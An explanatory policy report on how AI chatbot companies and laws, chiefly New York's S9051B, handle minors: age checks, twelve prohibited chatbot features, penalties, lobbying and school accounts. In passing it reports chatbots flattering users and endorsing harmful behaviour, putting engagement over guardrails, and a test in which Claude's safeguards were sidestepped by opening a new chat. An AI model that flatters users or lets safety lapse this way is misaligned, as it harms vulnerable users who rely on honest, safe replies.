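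One of Altman's examples shows why it is difficult to apply the same rules to teenagers and adults. He thinks ChatGPT should help an adult novelist write a story in which a character dies by suicide, but should refuse a teenager the same help because the story may be a way of asking about suicide. If OpenAI can't tell the two users apart, it has to either refuse to help the novelist or take a risk with the teenager. Telling them apart requires information about both. Altman acknowledged that asking for identity documents compromises adults' privacy but called this "a worthy tradeoff".

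Age prediction reduces adults' privacy even if OpenAI never asks them for a document. Altman compares conversations with ChatGPT to those with a doctor, yet the age model uses the topics people discuss. Adults can write to OpenAI to object, or they can end the analysis by verifying their age, which requires giving Persona a selfie or document. Opponents of legally required age checks raise similar objections.

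Other critics want OpenAI to intrude more. Fowler argues that it should either identify teenagers much faster or check ages more strictly before giving anyone access. Jenny Kim, a lawyer at Boies Schiller Flexner, criticized the adult-content plan, saying OpenAI was "using people like guinea pigs" and asking how it would keep children out. To meet these demands, OpenAI would have to collect more data about adults or mistake more of them for minors. The disagreement among critics supports Altman's claim that the principles conflict, though it doesn't show that OpenAI has balanced them correctly.

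Another reply is that OpenAI could avoid much of the conflict by making ChatGPT safer for everyone. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argues that the teen version amounts to an admission that OpenAI knows its chatbot is harmful and knows how to make it less so. Elgan says the company leaves the harmful features on for adults because they are profitable. Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Koh that filters for young people should be the default for all users. This default would protect teenagers who lie about their age or don't log in, and it would work without age prediction for people who never changed it.

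This reply is much stronger for some restrictions than for others. A ban on violent roleplay would prevent adults from writing many ordinary thrillers with ChatGPT, and a historian may need the details of how a weapon worked. But few adults would lose anything important if ChatGPT stopped implying that it had feelings or encouraging them to depend on it. The adult deaths described in the lawsuits against OpenAI are a reason to extend those protections to adults too. Elgan's explanation is plausible, because advertising gives OpenAI a reason to keep adults talking. But adults also ask for warmth, and a company can give customers what they want without intending to harm them.

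OpenAI currently gives adults only some choice over whether to have the protections it gives teenagers, though letting them decide for themselves would fit its own principle. An adult can turn on "Reduce sensitive content", but OpenAI warns that this does not restore all of them. A 19-year-old who worries about becoming too attached to ChatGPT can't choose the teen version.

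## New York's chatbot law and the pressure to comply

Someone who tells ChatGPT that they are an adult normally gets the adult version unless OpenAI's model later flags the account. From 1 January 2027, New York will instead require companies to withhold twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour from each user in the state until they have checked that the user is an adult.

The state Assembly passed the bill, S9051B, unanimously on 5 June 2026, a few days after the Senate, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave the starting date as 1 June 2027, but the date in the bill is 1 January.

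### Which chatbots the law covers

The law applies to any generative AI system with a written or spoken interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" (New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026)). The term for such a system, "covered AI companion", is misleading because the law also covers products that aren't designed or sold as companions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini seem to fit the definition, although Bot Mutiny found no ruling or regulation that applies it to a particular product.

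An earlier version of the bill used the term "advanced chatbot." The Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the term's definition would cover homework tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants. Legislators changed the term but kept the definition. They had some reason to include general assistants, since 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds in a RAND survey said they had used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed (cited in Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

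The law's exemptions are narrow. They cover chatbots offered solely for customer service, or solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", if the chatbots can't respond on other subjects. A shop's chatbot that can also discuss a customer's divorce is therefore not exempt. The law also exempts systems that businesses use internally.

The duty applies to whoever provides the chatbot to the user, so a developer who builds a tutoring app on Claude is responsible for what the app tells a child. The law protects users who are physically in New York, wherever the company is based.

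### The twelve prohibited features

The table puts the twelve features into plain language, with invented examples.

| The chatbot may not | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Speaking as a character from a television series |
| State or imply a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | "As your therapist, I'd suggest..." |
| Offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks | "Please don't go yet" |
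| Flatter the user or agree sycophantically | Calling a weak essay brilliant |
| Bring up the user's emotions without a prompt | "You seem sad today", during a maths exercise |
| Use health or other personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Asking about last week's panic attack |
| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Denying that it is software |
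| Simulate companionship or deceive minors in any other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation | None so far |
| Encourage or help with suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or the illegal or harmful use of alcohol and drugs | Writing a starvation diet |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional or adult help | "Don't tell your mother about this" |
| Put engagement ahead of its guardrails | Continuing a dangerous roleplay so that the user stays |
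| Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Explicit roleplay |

Few companies would defend a chatbot that promotes self-harm, and OpenAI's teen version is already meant to avoid romance and claims to have feelings. The rules on opinions, flattery and memory go further, because they restrict behaviour that many adults like and that companies have treated as a selling point.

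Flattery is also hard to remove. Models learn it in training, when developers use human feedback to make them helpful, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The analysis cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. Users also came to trust the flattering models and wanted to use them more, so a company that trains its model to flatter less may find that people use it less.

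The law's wording leaves it unclear whether much ordinary conversation is legal. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection. If a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", the reply could count as encouragement or as a violation. The law covers features that produce the listed behaviour "at any point" in an interaction, so a chatbot that usually complies might still break the law with a single reply.

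The memory rule could make some children less safe. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the allergy information to warn the child. The same problem could arise with suicide. When Common Sense Media tested Claude, testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking got information about harmful substances by opening a new chat. The obvious fix is for Claude to remember those signs across chats, but in New York that could mean using a minor's mental health information from an earlier session.

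A company could argue that a separate safety monitor isn't a feature of the conversation, and the attorney general could clarify this in regulations. The rule does have a purpose, since a character that remembers a teenager's troubles feels more like a friend, which was the main objection to Character.AI's open-ended chat. An exception for safety warnings would keep most of the rule's benefit.

### Which age checks count

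Until the attorney general issues rules, a company must use a "reasonable" age-assurance method that guards against circumvention and keeps as little information as possible. It can rely on a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either avoid government-issued identification or keep the user anonymous to the company.

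Anthropic's ban on minors won't satisfy these rules, because many of its users have only declared that they are adults. Anthropic will have to check its New York users' ages in some other way or make sure Claude has none of the twelve features. SpaceXSI will have to change more, since Grok relies on a self-reported birthdate.

OpenAI's age prediction might qualify, although a regulator could object that it reportedly missed about 12% of minors. The law also requires companies to delete information they collect for an age check "immediately" after the attempt. Persona keeps ChatGPT users' selfies and documents for up to seven days, so OpenAI will probably have to change that practice in New York.

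A company probably doesn't break New York's law if a 15-year-old passes its age check with an older brother's licence. The law defines a "covered minor" as a user the company actually knows to be under 18, so a company that is fooled despite an acceptable check hasn't provided the features to a covered minor. This standard can work alongside the duty to check every user, although the Business Council complained that the two contradict each other. Unlike COPPA, New York's law gives a company no advantage in not knowing its users' ages, because a company that hasn't checked a user's age breaks the law even if that user is an adult.

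### Three ways to comply

A company can remove the twelve features for everyone in New York, check users' ages, or stop offering its chatbot there. It can also give everyone a restricted version and unlock the twelve features for adults who pass an age check.

Suppose a chatbot has 2 million users in New York, each worth $20 a year:

- **Leaving** would cost $40 million a year.
- **Checking ages** at 50 cents per user would cost $1 million. If 10% of users quit because of the check, the company would also lose $4 million a year. The loss would be smaller if some of them accepted the restricted version instead.
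- **Removing the features for everyone** would cost $2 million a year if 5% of users left because they found the chatbot dull.

These figures are assumptions, but leaving New York is by far the most expensive choice unless adults react very strongly to the changes. Removing the features looks cheapest, but the figures leave out the work of preventing prohibited replies to all 2 million users. If the company checked ages instead, its replies to adults who had passed the check couldn't break this law.

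The best choice also depends on the product. An assistant that people use mainly for facts and code would keep most of its value without opinions or flattery. A platform like Character.AI sells conversations with invented people, which the first item in the table forbids. Removing those conversations would amount to closing the platform, so companion chatbots will have to check ages or leave New York.

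Companies' behaviour in January should give some evidence about their motives. A company that applies the new limits only in New York is probably just obeying the law. Applying them across the country would be weaker evidence of concern for children, since the company might only want to avoid the cost of maintaining two versions.

### What 1,000 violations could cost

Courts can impose civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so 1,000 violations could cost $25 million. But the law doesn't define what counts as a single violation. It forbids providing unsafe features "to a covered user", which suggests one violation per user. It also describes those features by the outputs they generate, which would let the attorney general argue for counting each conversation or even each reply.

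The choice of unit matters enormously. Suppose 1,000 unchecked users each have ten conversations, and each conversation contains three prohibited replies.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Offering one prohibited feature | 1 | $25,000 |
| Each user | 1,000 | $25 million |
| Each conversation | 10,000 | $250 million |
| Each reply | 30,000 | $750 million |

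A judge can impose less than the maximum and would be unlikely to impose the amount in the table's last row for a few compliments. Other legislation is clearer about how penalties are counted. New York's earlier law on AI companions allows penalties of up to $15,000 per day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The version of SB 1119 before California's Assembly in July counted violations per child, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

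The penalty doesn't depend on a company's size. At the maximum penalty, the chatbot with $40 million in New York revenue would lose a year's worth of that revenue after 1,600 violations. A startup with 20,000 users in the state, each also worth $20, would lose a year's worth after 16. Small companies therefore have more reason to leave New York.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Besides imposing a penalty, a court can make a company pay damages, give up its profits, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and "any algorithm trained in such data". Losing a model could harm a company more than a fine would. The law also cancels contract terms that shift liability to users in exchange for access, so a company can't avoid liability by making parents accept responsibility, as Grok's terms do.

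### California, app stores, Congress and Brazil

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes it as the first companion chatbot law with protections tailored to minors. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps against sexual material. Companies don't have to check ages. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so California relies partly on private lawsuits, which New York doesn't allow.

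*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that California added requirements for risk assessments and independent audits in September 2026. Brinsa points out that these requirements give a company a process to follow, whereas New York judges the company by what its chatbot tells a child.

Several states have made app stores share users' ages with apps, and Anthropic already uses such signals to block minors from Claude's mobile app. As enacted, California's version, AB 1043, mainly requires device makers and app stores to ask the account holder for an age and send apps an age range, starting on 1 January 2027, though Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* describes it as a duty to verify ages. The law treats a developer whose app receives the signal as knowing the user's age range, which can trigger the duties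 in SB 243. Utah and Texas went further with laws on age verification and parental consent.

The federal GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to check every user's age. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A Senate committee has advanced four other proposals on children's online safety, some of which concern chatbots, but they differ from a House package that several senators called "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

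Brazil's digital child-protection law took effect in March 2026. It covers online services that minors are likely to use, and it doesn't let them rely on users stating their own age to keep minors from unsuitable material. Fines can reach 10% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per violation. Because they are tied to revenue, these fines are a smaller risk to a startup than New York's, which could total many times what it earns.

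### Which company changes followed a legal duty

Few of the limits described so far began as a response to a law already in force.

| Change | Date | Related law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits only adults to Claude | By February 2024 | None of these laws existed |
| OpenAI adds parental controls | September 2025 | California required parental controls a year later |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | November 2025 | Resembles the GUARD Act, which senators introduced the day before the announcement |
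| OpenAI introduces age prediction | January 2026 | OpenAI cites Brazil's law, which took effect two months later |
| Meta closes its AI characters to teenagers | January 2026 | None; a New Mexico judge ordered narrower limits in August |
| Anthropic blocks minors through app stores | State by state | Anthropic cites state app-store laws |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Resembles parts of New York's law, which Hochul had not yet signed |

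Anthropic's app-store block is the clearest case of compliance, since the company names the laws and follows their boundaries. The other changes came too early to be simple compliance, but companies may have been preparing for laws they expected. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens ten weeks after New York's legislature passed its bill. The teen version still doesn't meet all of the law's requirements. It lets teenagers keep ChatGPT's memory and make its tone warmer, and OpenAI will probably have to restrict at least the memory in New York.

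A company's product can also resemble a law because legislators copied the company. SB 1119 builds on a framework that OpenAI helped propose, so its similarity to OpenAI's existing controls is weak evidence about why OpenAI built them.

### What companies lobbied for

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed New York's bill from the start. CCIA (2026) told the state Senate in February that state rules for digital services can affect its members across the country. In June, Sepe (2026) asked legislators in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* to protect users under 13 instead of under 18, to avoid restricting teenagers' access to information. That change would also have let companies offer teenagers the full product.

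The Business Council wanted the attorney general alone to enforce the law. The version it criticised let injured people sue for punitive damages, presumed in some self-harm cases that the chatbot was to blame, and barred chatbots from calling themselves "I". The final law contains none of these provisions. The group also wanted a narrower definition and an exemption for educational tools, but got neither. The changes made the law much less risky for companies, though their timing doesn't prove that the group's arguments caused them.

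The fight over SB 243 in California went better for the industry. Technology companies and their allies spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against the state's child-safety bills, according to a campaign group cited in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. CalMatters (2025) reported that CCIA opposed SB 243 at first but supported it after legislators amended it, while Common Sense Media and another advocacy group withdrew their support. The advocates preferred AB 1064, which would have kept minors off companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual behaviour. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 but said he would work on a new bill the following year. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed industry pressure for the veto.

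Companies also support laws that suit them. PYMNTS's *California Tops States for AI and Social Platforms Accountability Rules* reported that OpenAI called California's 2025 legislation a "meaningful move forward" and that Google called the app-store law a "thoughtful approach". Google runs an app store, so it gains from a law that lets it ask for a user's age without requiring proof. Meta has publicly supported putting the duty on app stores, which would spare it some of the cost and blame. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that Google was helping to draft state laws while seeking exemptions for some of its key products.

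OpenAI went furthest by working with Common Sense Media, one of its harshest critics, on a California ballot measure to regulate chatbots. They dropped it after other child-safety groups objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature. The measure would have given OpenAI predictable rules that it had helped write. OpenAI can also afford compliance more easily than new competitors can, and a group representing startups made a similar complaint about SB 1119. These advantages make support for regulation weak evidence of concern for children, though OpenAI's support may still be sincere.

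The law's supporters had interests too. Hochul was campaigning for re-election when she signed it, and its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, was running for Congress. Common Sense Media, which praised it as the strongest law of its kind in the country, had helped develop it, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

### Adults' privacy and parents' choices

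The most common objection to mandatory age checks is that adults lose privacy. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or an abusive partner may not want to show their face or an identity document first, even if the company promises to delete the data. A database of such documents would also attract thieves.

New York's law partly addresses this objection by limiting how companies use and keep the information, but it doesn't guarantee anonymity. Companies must offer an alternative to government identification, but that alternative can be a selfie, which some people will find just as intrusive. A specialist such as Yoti could check the selfie without revealing the user's identity to the chatbot company, though Yoti would still see the selfie.

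Supporters' better reply is that adults who refuse an age check can still use the chatbot, because the law only requires companies to withhold the twelve features from them. An adult who wants help with a tax form loses very little, though one who writes erotic fiction or relies on the chatbot to remember details of a chronic illness loses more.

Parents have less choice than adults because the law has no exception for parental consent. A mother can't, for example, let her 17-year-old use a chatbot that remembers his diabetes. The July version of SB 1119 would have let parents turn memory on. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, makes a similar complaint about a federal bill. Ambrose also wants laws to give parents more control, and considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective ideas borrowed from social media regulation.

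### Free-speech challenges

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns (Brinsa). Courts are usually suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, and a ban on "personal opinions" appears to be one. A vague law also leads companies to block lawful speech to be safe. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

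The state can reply that it regulates the design of a product. Judge Conway's ruling in the Character.AI case partly supports this argument, because she wasn't prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But several of New York's "design features" just describe what a chatbot may not tell a user.

Two Supreme Court decisions suggest that courts could uphold some parts of the law and strike down others. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, because states may keep such material from minors and the burden on adults was incidental. That ruling helps New York defend its rule on sexually explicit content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to let states create new categories of speech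 to keep from children. That ruling makes the rules on opinions and flattery harder to defend. If a court struck those rules down, a clause in the law could keep the rest in force.

App-store laws have run into the same problem. In December 2025, a federal judge preliminarily blocked the Texas law in a case brought by CCIA, comparing the law to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. However, the Texas law covered nearly all apps, while New York's covers particular chatbot features. Bot Mutiny had found no court decision on New York's law by the end of October.

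### Different rules in different states

LaCasse's article *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Companies complain that they must follow a patchwork of rules. Most of the differences only make compliance more expensive, since a company can meet the strictest standard everywhere. Two states' laws truly conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other.

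New York's memory rule could conflict with California's requirements. If California expects a company to notice that a child is in growing danger over several days, the company may need to use information that New York restricts. It could run different systems in the two states, but a child who travels between them would get different protection in each. A federal law could replace the differing state laws. Companies would gain most from a federal law that was weaker than New York's and overrode it, which is why child-safety groups are wary of federal legislation.

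### Whether mandatory checks would protect teenagers

Critics are right that no age check is reliable. Teenagers can borrow documents, age estimates from selfies are inaccurate for people close to 18, and age prediction misses minors who behave like adults. None of the evidence from ChatGPT or Character.AI shows that an age check has reduced harm.

New York's default makes such errors less serious, though. A teenager who claims to be an adult would start with the restricted version and have to pass an age check to leave it. Many who only want help with homework won't bother, but those attached to a companion chatbot may well try.

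## Classroom accounts for schools

New York's law requires companies to find out which users are adults, and every method either requires something from the user or is sometimes wrong. Schools already know how old their students are, so some companies, unions and districts argue that students should use AI through school-managed accounts with extra guardrails rather than consumer accounts that anyone can open.

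### The case for school accounts

A school knows its students' ages from enrolment records, whereas OpenAI's age prediction can only estimate them, and no student has to take a selfie to prove their age. A district can also negotiate terms that a 14-year-old signing up alone would have to accept as written. It can refuse to sign until the company promises not to train models on students' chats, and can sue if the company breaks that promise. A teacher can choose the task, watch the class work and notice when a student is in trouble.

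OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Teens for use outside school and ChatGPT for Teachers as the institution-managed product. In August 2026, it gave the reason that "educators should remain in control of AI experiences in classrooms". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argues that parents will trust AI in schools only if the contracts "have teeth", Sparks (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*.

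New York City has taken a much stricter approach. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the city has barred students up to 8th grade from using generative AI for the 2026–27 school year, which affects nearly 600,000 children. It allows exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English. Up to 50,000 high school students can join pilots of five vetted programs, always with a trained teacher present. One of the programs, Quill, helps students with close reading for at most 15 minutes a week. The city prohibits companion chatbots in every grade.

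The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with about 1.9 million members, supports contracts but doesn't think they are enough for young children. In May, its president, Randi Weingarten, called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools and on "social companion" chatbots for under-16s, according to the AFT. Michael Mulgrew, who leads its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, told Sparks that he still supported the city's ban and wanted trained teachers to examine the materials before anyone considered lifting it.

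Los Angeles had already tried something close to the companies' proposal. Students aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools once they had completed a digital citizenship course, according to K-12 Dive. In September, the district withdrew that access for the school year while it reviewed its safeguards. Meg Leta Jones, who studies technology and families at Georgetown University, hopes such pauses will produce ideas for safe school products. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) quotes her as saying, "Right now, we're just not even close."

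### Two of the four main products exclude students

The argument depends on students using the accounts. Google and Microsoft sell schools a chatbot for students, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's school products are for staff.

| Product | Can minors log in? | What staff can see | Does the company train models on chats? | Price | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in school accounts | Yes, at any age, if the school turns it on | Administrators can search chats | No | Free with a school's Google accounts | 2025 |
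| Copilot Chat in school accounts | Yes, from 13, if the school turns it on | Administrators can search chats | No | No extra charge; a fuller version costs $18 per user a month | 2025 |
| ChatGPT for Teachers | No | Administrators can manage accounts | Not by default | Free for verified US teachers until June 2027 | November 2025 |
| Claude for Teachers | No | A district can read its members' chats | No | Free for verified US educators until 30 July 2028 | Late 2026 |

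Google applies stricter content filters to students under 18. Microsoft offers schools a program called Learning Zone, which it promotes as giving teachers "real-time visibility into student activity" (quoted by Sparks). ChatGPT for Teachers and Claude for Teachers have less need for filters for minors because their users are adults. They mostly add lesson-planning tools and privacy terms to the ordinary chatbot.

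According to Anthropic's help page *Claude for Teachers*, the owner of a district's account can turn on a tool that reads or deletes any member's chats, so the people being supervised are teachers. Teachers can also sign up on their own with a school email address, without joining the district's account.

Anthropic says that limiting the product to educators is "consistent with Claude's 18-and-over policy". The difficulty of checking ages probably isn't the only reason for that policy, since schools could supply every student's age and Anthropic still excludes students, leaving Google and Microsoft to compete for them. Anthropic may believe that Claude isn't ready for minors. It may also want to avoid direct responsibility for them, which would explain why it lets other companies build products for minors on its models.

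### The agreement between Anthropic and the teachers' unions

On 10 November 2026, the AFT and the UFT announced a legally binding agreement with Anthropic. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that it took effect the same day. The agreement's text is the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) from the National Academy for AI Instruction. The AFT set up the academy in 2025 to train teachers to use AI, through a five-year, $23 million partnership with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft signed its version of the standard in September. *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Weingarten as saying at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic had "expressed willingness" to adopt it too.

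Anthropic's central promise is not to use what students and educators enter, or the replies they get, to train or improve any AI model. The promise also covers data from which the company has removed names, and it continues after the agreement ends. The only exception is for detecting and preventing harm such as self-harm, grooming or threats of violence.

Telemetry, a separate category, has less protection. It consists of technical records of how people use the product, after the company has removed anything that could reasonably identify them. Companies may use telemetry to improve their products, but not to train generative models or build profiles. Sparks points out that researchers have often identified people from supposedly anonymous data. In her example, a student's essay mentions a family quarrel on holiday in Maine. Separately, a teacher asks for help writing to a child whose parents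 are divorcing after such a holiday. An AI system that connected the two could identify the child.

That example involves what people write, which the standard protects much more strictly than telemetry. Telemetry, such as a record of when a class logged in and which buttons it pressed, would reveal far less. The risk is real if a company separates the two categories carelessly, and a school can't easily check whether it has.

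When Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July, it said the product protected student information in line with the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records. Teachers could upload class lists, test data and attendance, according to Education Week (2026). In August, Sparks reported, Anthropic clarified that a teacher who uploaded student work without the district's approval might still break that law. On its help page, Anthropic now tells teachers without that approval to leave out anything that identifies a student. Teachers who sign up without their district's approval therefore can't safely use some of the advertised features.

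### Who can enforce it

The unions said the standard applies automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026). But the text of the standard binds the company only towards school customers that have opted in, and gives Anthropic 90 days from signing, until about 8 February 2027, to make the protections available to districts that ask. Anthropic may have agreed to more than the text requires, and a district that wants to be certain can ask for the terms in writing.

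Under the agreement that Microsoft signed with the National Academy for AI Instruction, the academy can enforce the standard if a company breaks its promises. The academy or the AFT can also remove the company from the standard and tell the public, after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Once the terms are in a district's own contract, the district can enforce them by ending the contract or seeking damages. Families aren't parties to the agreement and have no right under it to enforce its terms, so a parent who discovers a violation would have to persuade the district or the union to act, or rely on some other law.

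Damages could be very small. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* limits each side's liability, with some exceptions, to $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For a district that gets Claude for Teachers free, the limit would be $100. The standard offers districts the remedies "available under its agreement or applicable law", which may leave that limit in place unless a district negotiates a different one.

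A district could still ask for a court order, which would matter more than money if a company were training models on children's work. It could also stop using the product, but Anthropic would lose no revenue when the product is free. The union is probably a greater threat to Anthropic, because if it publicly announced that the company had broken a promise about children's data, every district Anthropic hopes to sign up would hear about it.

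The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it in writing. Microsoft's version also lets the company withdraw with 60 days' notice, although the bans on training and on selling data would continue.

### What the standard says about students

Under the standard, student data includes grades, prompts, replies, location and anything the product remembers about a student. Microsoft's version also has rules for products that students use themselves. These products may not have features that simulate friendship, encourage emotional attachment or keep students engaged for longer than the task requires. Schools must be able to apply stricter settings to children under 13 and to stop the AI from acting on a student's behalf, such as by submitting work.

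The standard is much more exact about data than about what a chatbot may tell a child. A company has to report a data breach within 72 hours and delete data within 180 days of a school's request. The company also has to "evaluate risk mitigations" for suicide, sexual content and violence, including crisis procedures. That wording sets no maximum rate of harmful replies, so a chatbot that failed as often as ChatGPT did in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's October test might comply if its maker had evaluated its safeguards.

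Anthropic has no student accounts that such rules could apply to. For now, its agreement mainly protects the student information that teachers enter, such as an essay or a list of children who need help with reading. This information deserves protection, but age limits on chatbots serve a different purpose.

The definition of a covered product also leaves gaps. It requires an agreement between the school and the AI company, so Anthropic's promise appears not to cover a tutoring app that another firm has built on Claude, even though students may talk to the same model there. The definition excludes general office software too, unless the company designed it primarily for education. This matters more for Microsoft, whose ordinary word-processing and presentation programs are in many classrooms.

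### Evidence on learning

Research on AI's educational value is mixed, as Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) notes. Some studies have found that AI tutors improve learning, while others link AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking.

In autumn 2023, Bastani and colleagues compared an ordinary chatbot with a classroom version among nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). They randomly assigned classes to practise maths with only their usual materials, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that gave hints written by teachers and avoided giving the answer. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher.

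All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had no chatbot. The guardrails in the tutoring version prevented this harm, but students who used it scored only about as well as those without a chatbot. The model was GPT-4, so a current one might do better.

The experiment supports guardrails more than it supports school accounts as such, since any teenager can already use ChatGPT's Study Mode at home. But users can easily leave Study Mode, while the students in Turkey couldn't switch to the ordinary chatbot. A school account could add that restriction, so a district that wants the benefit should ask whether students can turn the tutoring mode off.

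Some evidence also supports giving AI to the adult. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), by Wang and colleagues at Stanford, describes a randomised trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 school students, in which an AI system suggested to some of the tutors what to say next. Students whose tutors had the system were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of the lowest-rated tutors. None of the students had to talk to a chatbot. This is the best argument for products like Claude for Teachers, though advice during a live lesson is different from help with planning one.

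### Evidence on safety

The safety tests of ChatGPT and Claude described earlier used consumer accounts, so they can't show whether a school account would answer a suicidal student any better. A tester could find out fairly easily by sending the same prompts to a school account and a consumer account with the same registered age and comparing the replies. Districts are in a good position to demand such a test before they sign a contract.

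Microsoft's version of the standard requires the company to fund an independent, peer-reviewed study within 12 months, and gives it no say over the researchers or their findings. The study will examine whether school AI products work equally well for different groups of students, such as those with disabilities, but equal performance would not establish that the products are safe.

A coalition of students, parents, teachers and outside experts will assess New York City's pilots and publish a report, which may add to the evidence. But the city's announcement doesn't mention a comparison group, and students will use the programs for only 15 minutes a week, or nine hours over a 36-week school year. That is probably too little to affect exam results much or for a student to become attached to a chatbot. Good results would support brief, supervised use of a reading program, but not use of an open-ended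 chatbot that students can also take home.

### How much can a teacher supervise?

If 30 students each send ten messages to a chatbot in 15 minutes, the teacher would have to read one every three seconds, with no time to look at the replies or help anyone. In practice, teachers supervise by walking around the room and relying on software to flag problems. That software will make the same kinds of mistakes as the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents.

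Students are safer using a chatbot in a classroom than in their bedrooms. A student is unlikely to start a romance with a chatbot with a teacher nearby, and a set task gives the conversation a natural end. These advantages depend on the setting, so they disappear if the student can use the same account at home at night. A school that offers Gemini or Copilot could limit it to school hours, but students would then lose the homework help that many of them want.

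Monitoring can also drive students away from school chatbots. A teenager who knows that the school can search their chats may not ask about an abusive parent or an eating disorder there, and may ask a consumer chatbot instead. Schools could reduce the problem by telling students plainly who can read what and when an adult will step in, though some students would still prefer to use a chatbot on their phones.

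### Free accounts and the transfer of responsibility

Companies have commercial reasons to give schools free accounts. EdSurge's *Anthropic Introduces Claude for Teachers* (2026) called the launch the latest effort by a technology giant "to win over educators and districts", and Chalkbeat's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Teachers* (2026) described a race to dominate classroom AI. In August, Anthropic extended the offer to whole districts and promised a free year to those that signed up by June 2027, according to its *Claude for Teachers, now available for schools and districts*. Anthropic's help page now gives July 2028 as the end of the free period. By then, teachers will have had up to two years to build lessons around Claude.

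Subscriptions alone can't be worth much to Anthropic. If a million teachers paid $10 a month, the company would earn $120 million a year, about 0.3% of its recent annual revenue. It probably has more to gain from influencing what students use later, or from a good reputation with parents and legislators. Google and Microsoft have a more direct interest in students' early habits, since students use their chatbots themselves and may stay with them after leaving school.

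The standard requires companies to let schools export their data free of charge and switch products without barriers. These rules limit one commercial benefit of school accounts by making it harder to lock in a district, though teachers may still prefer the tool they know.

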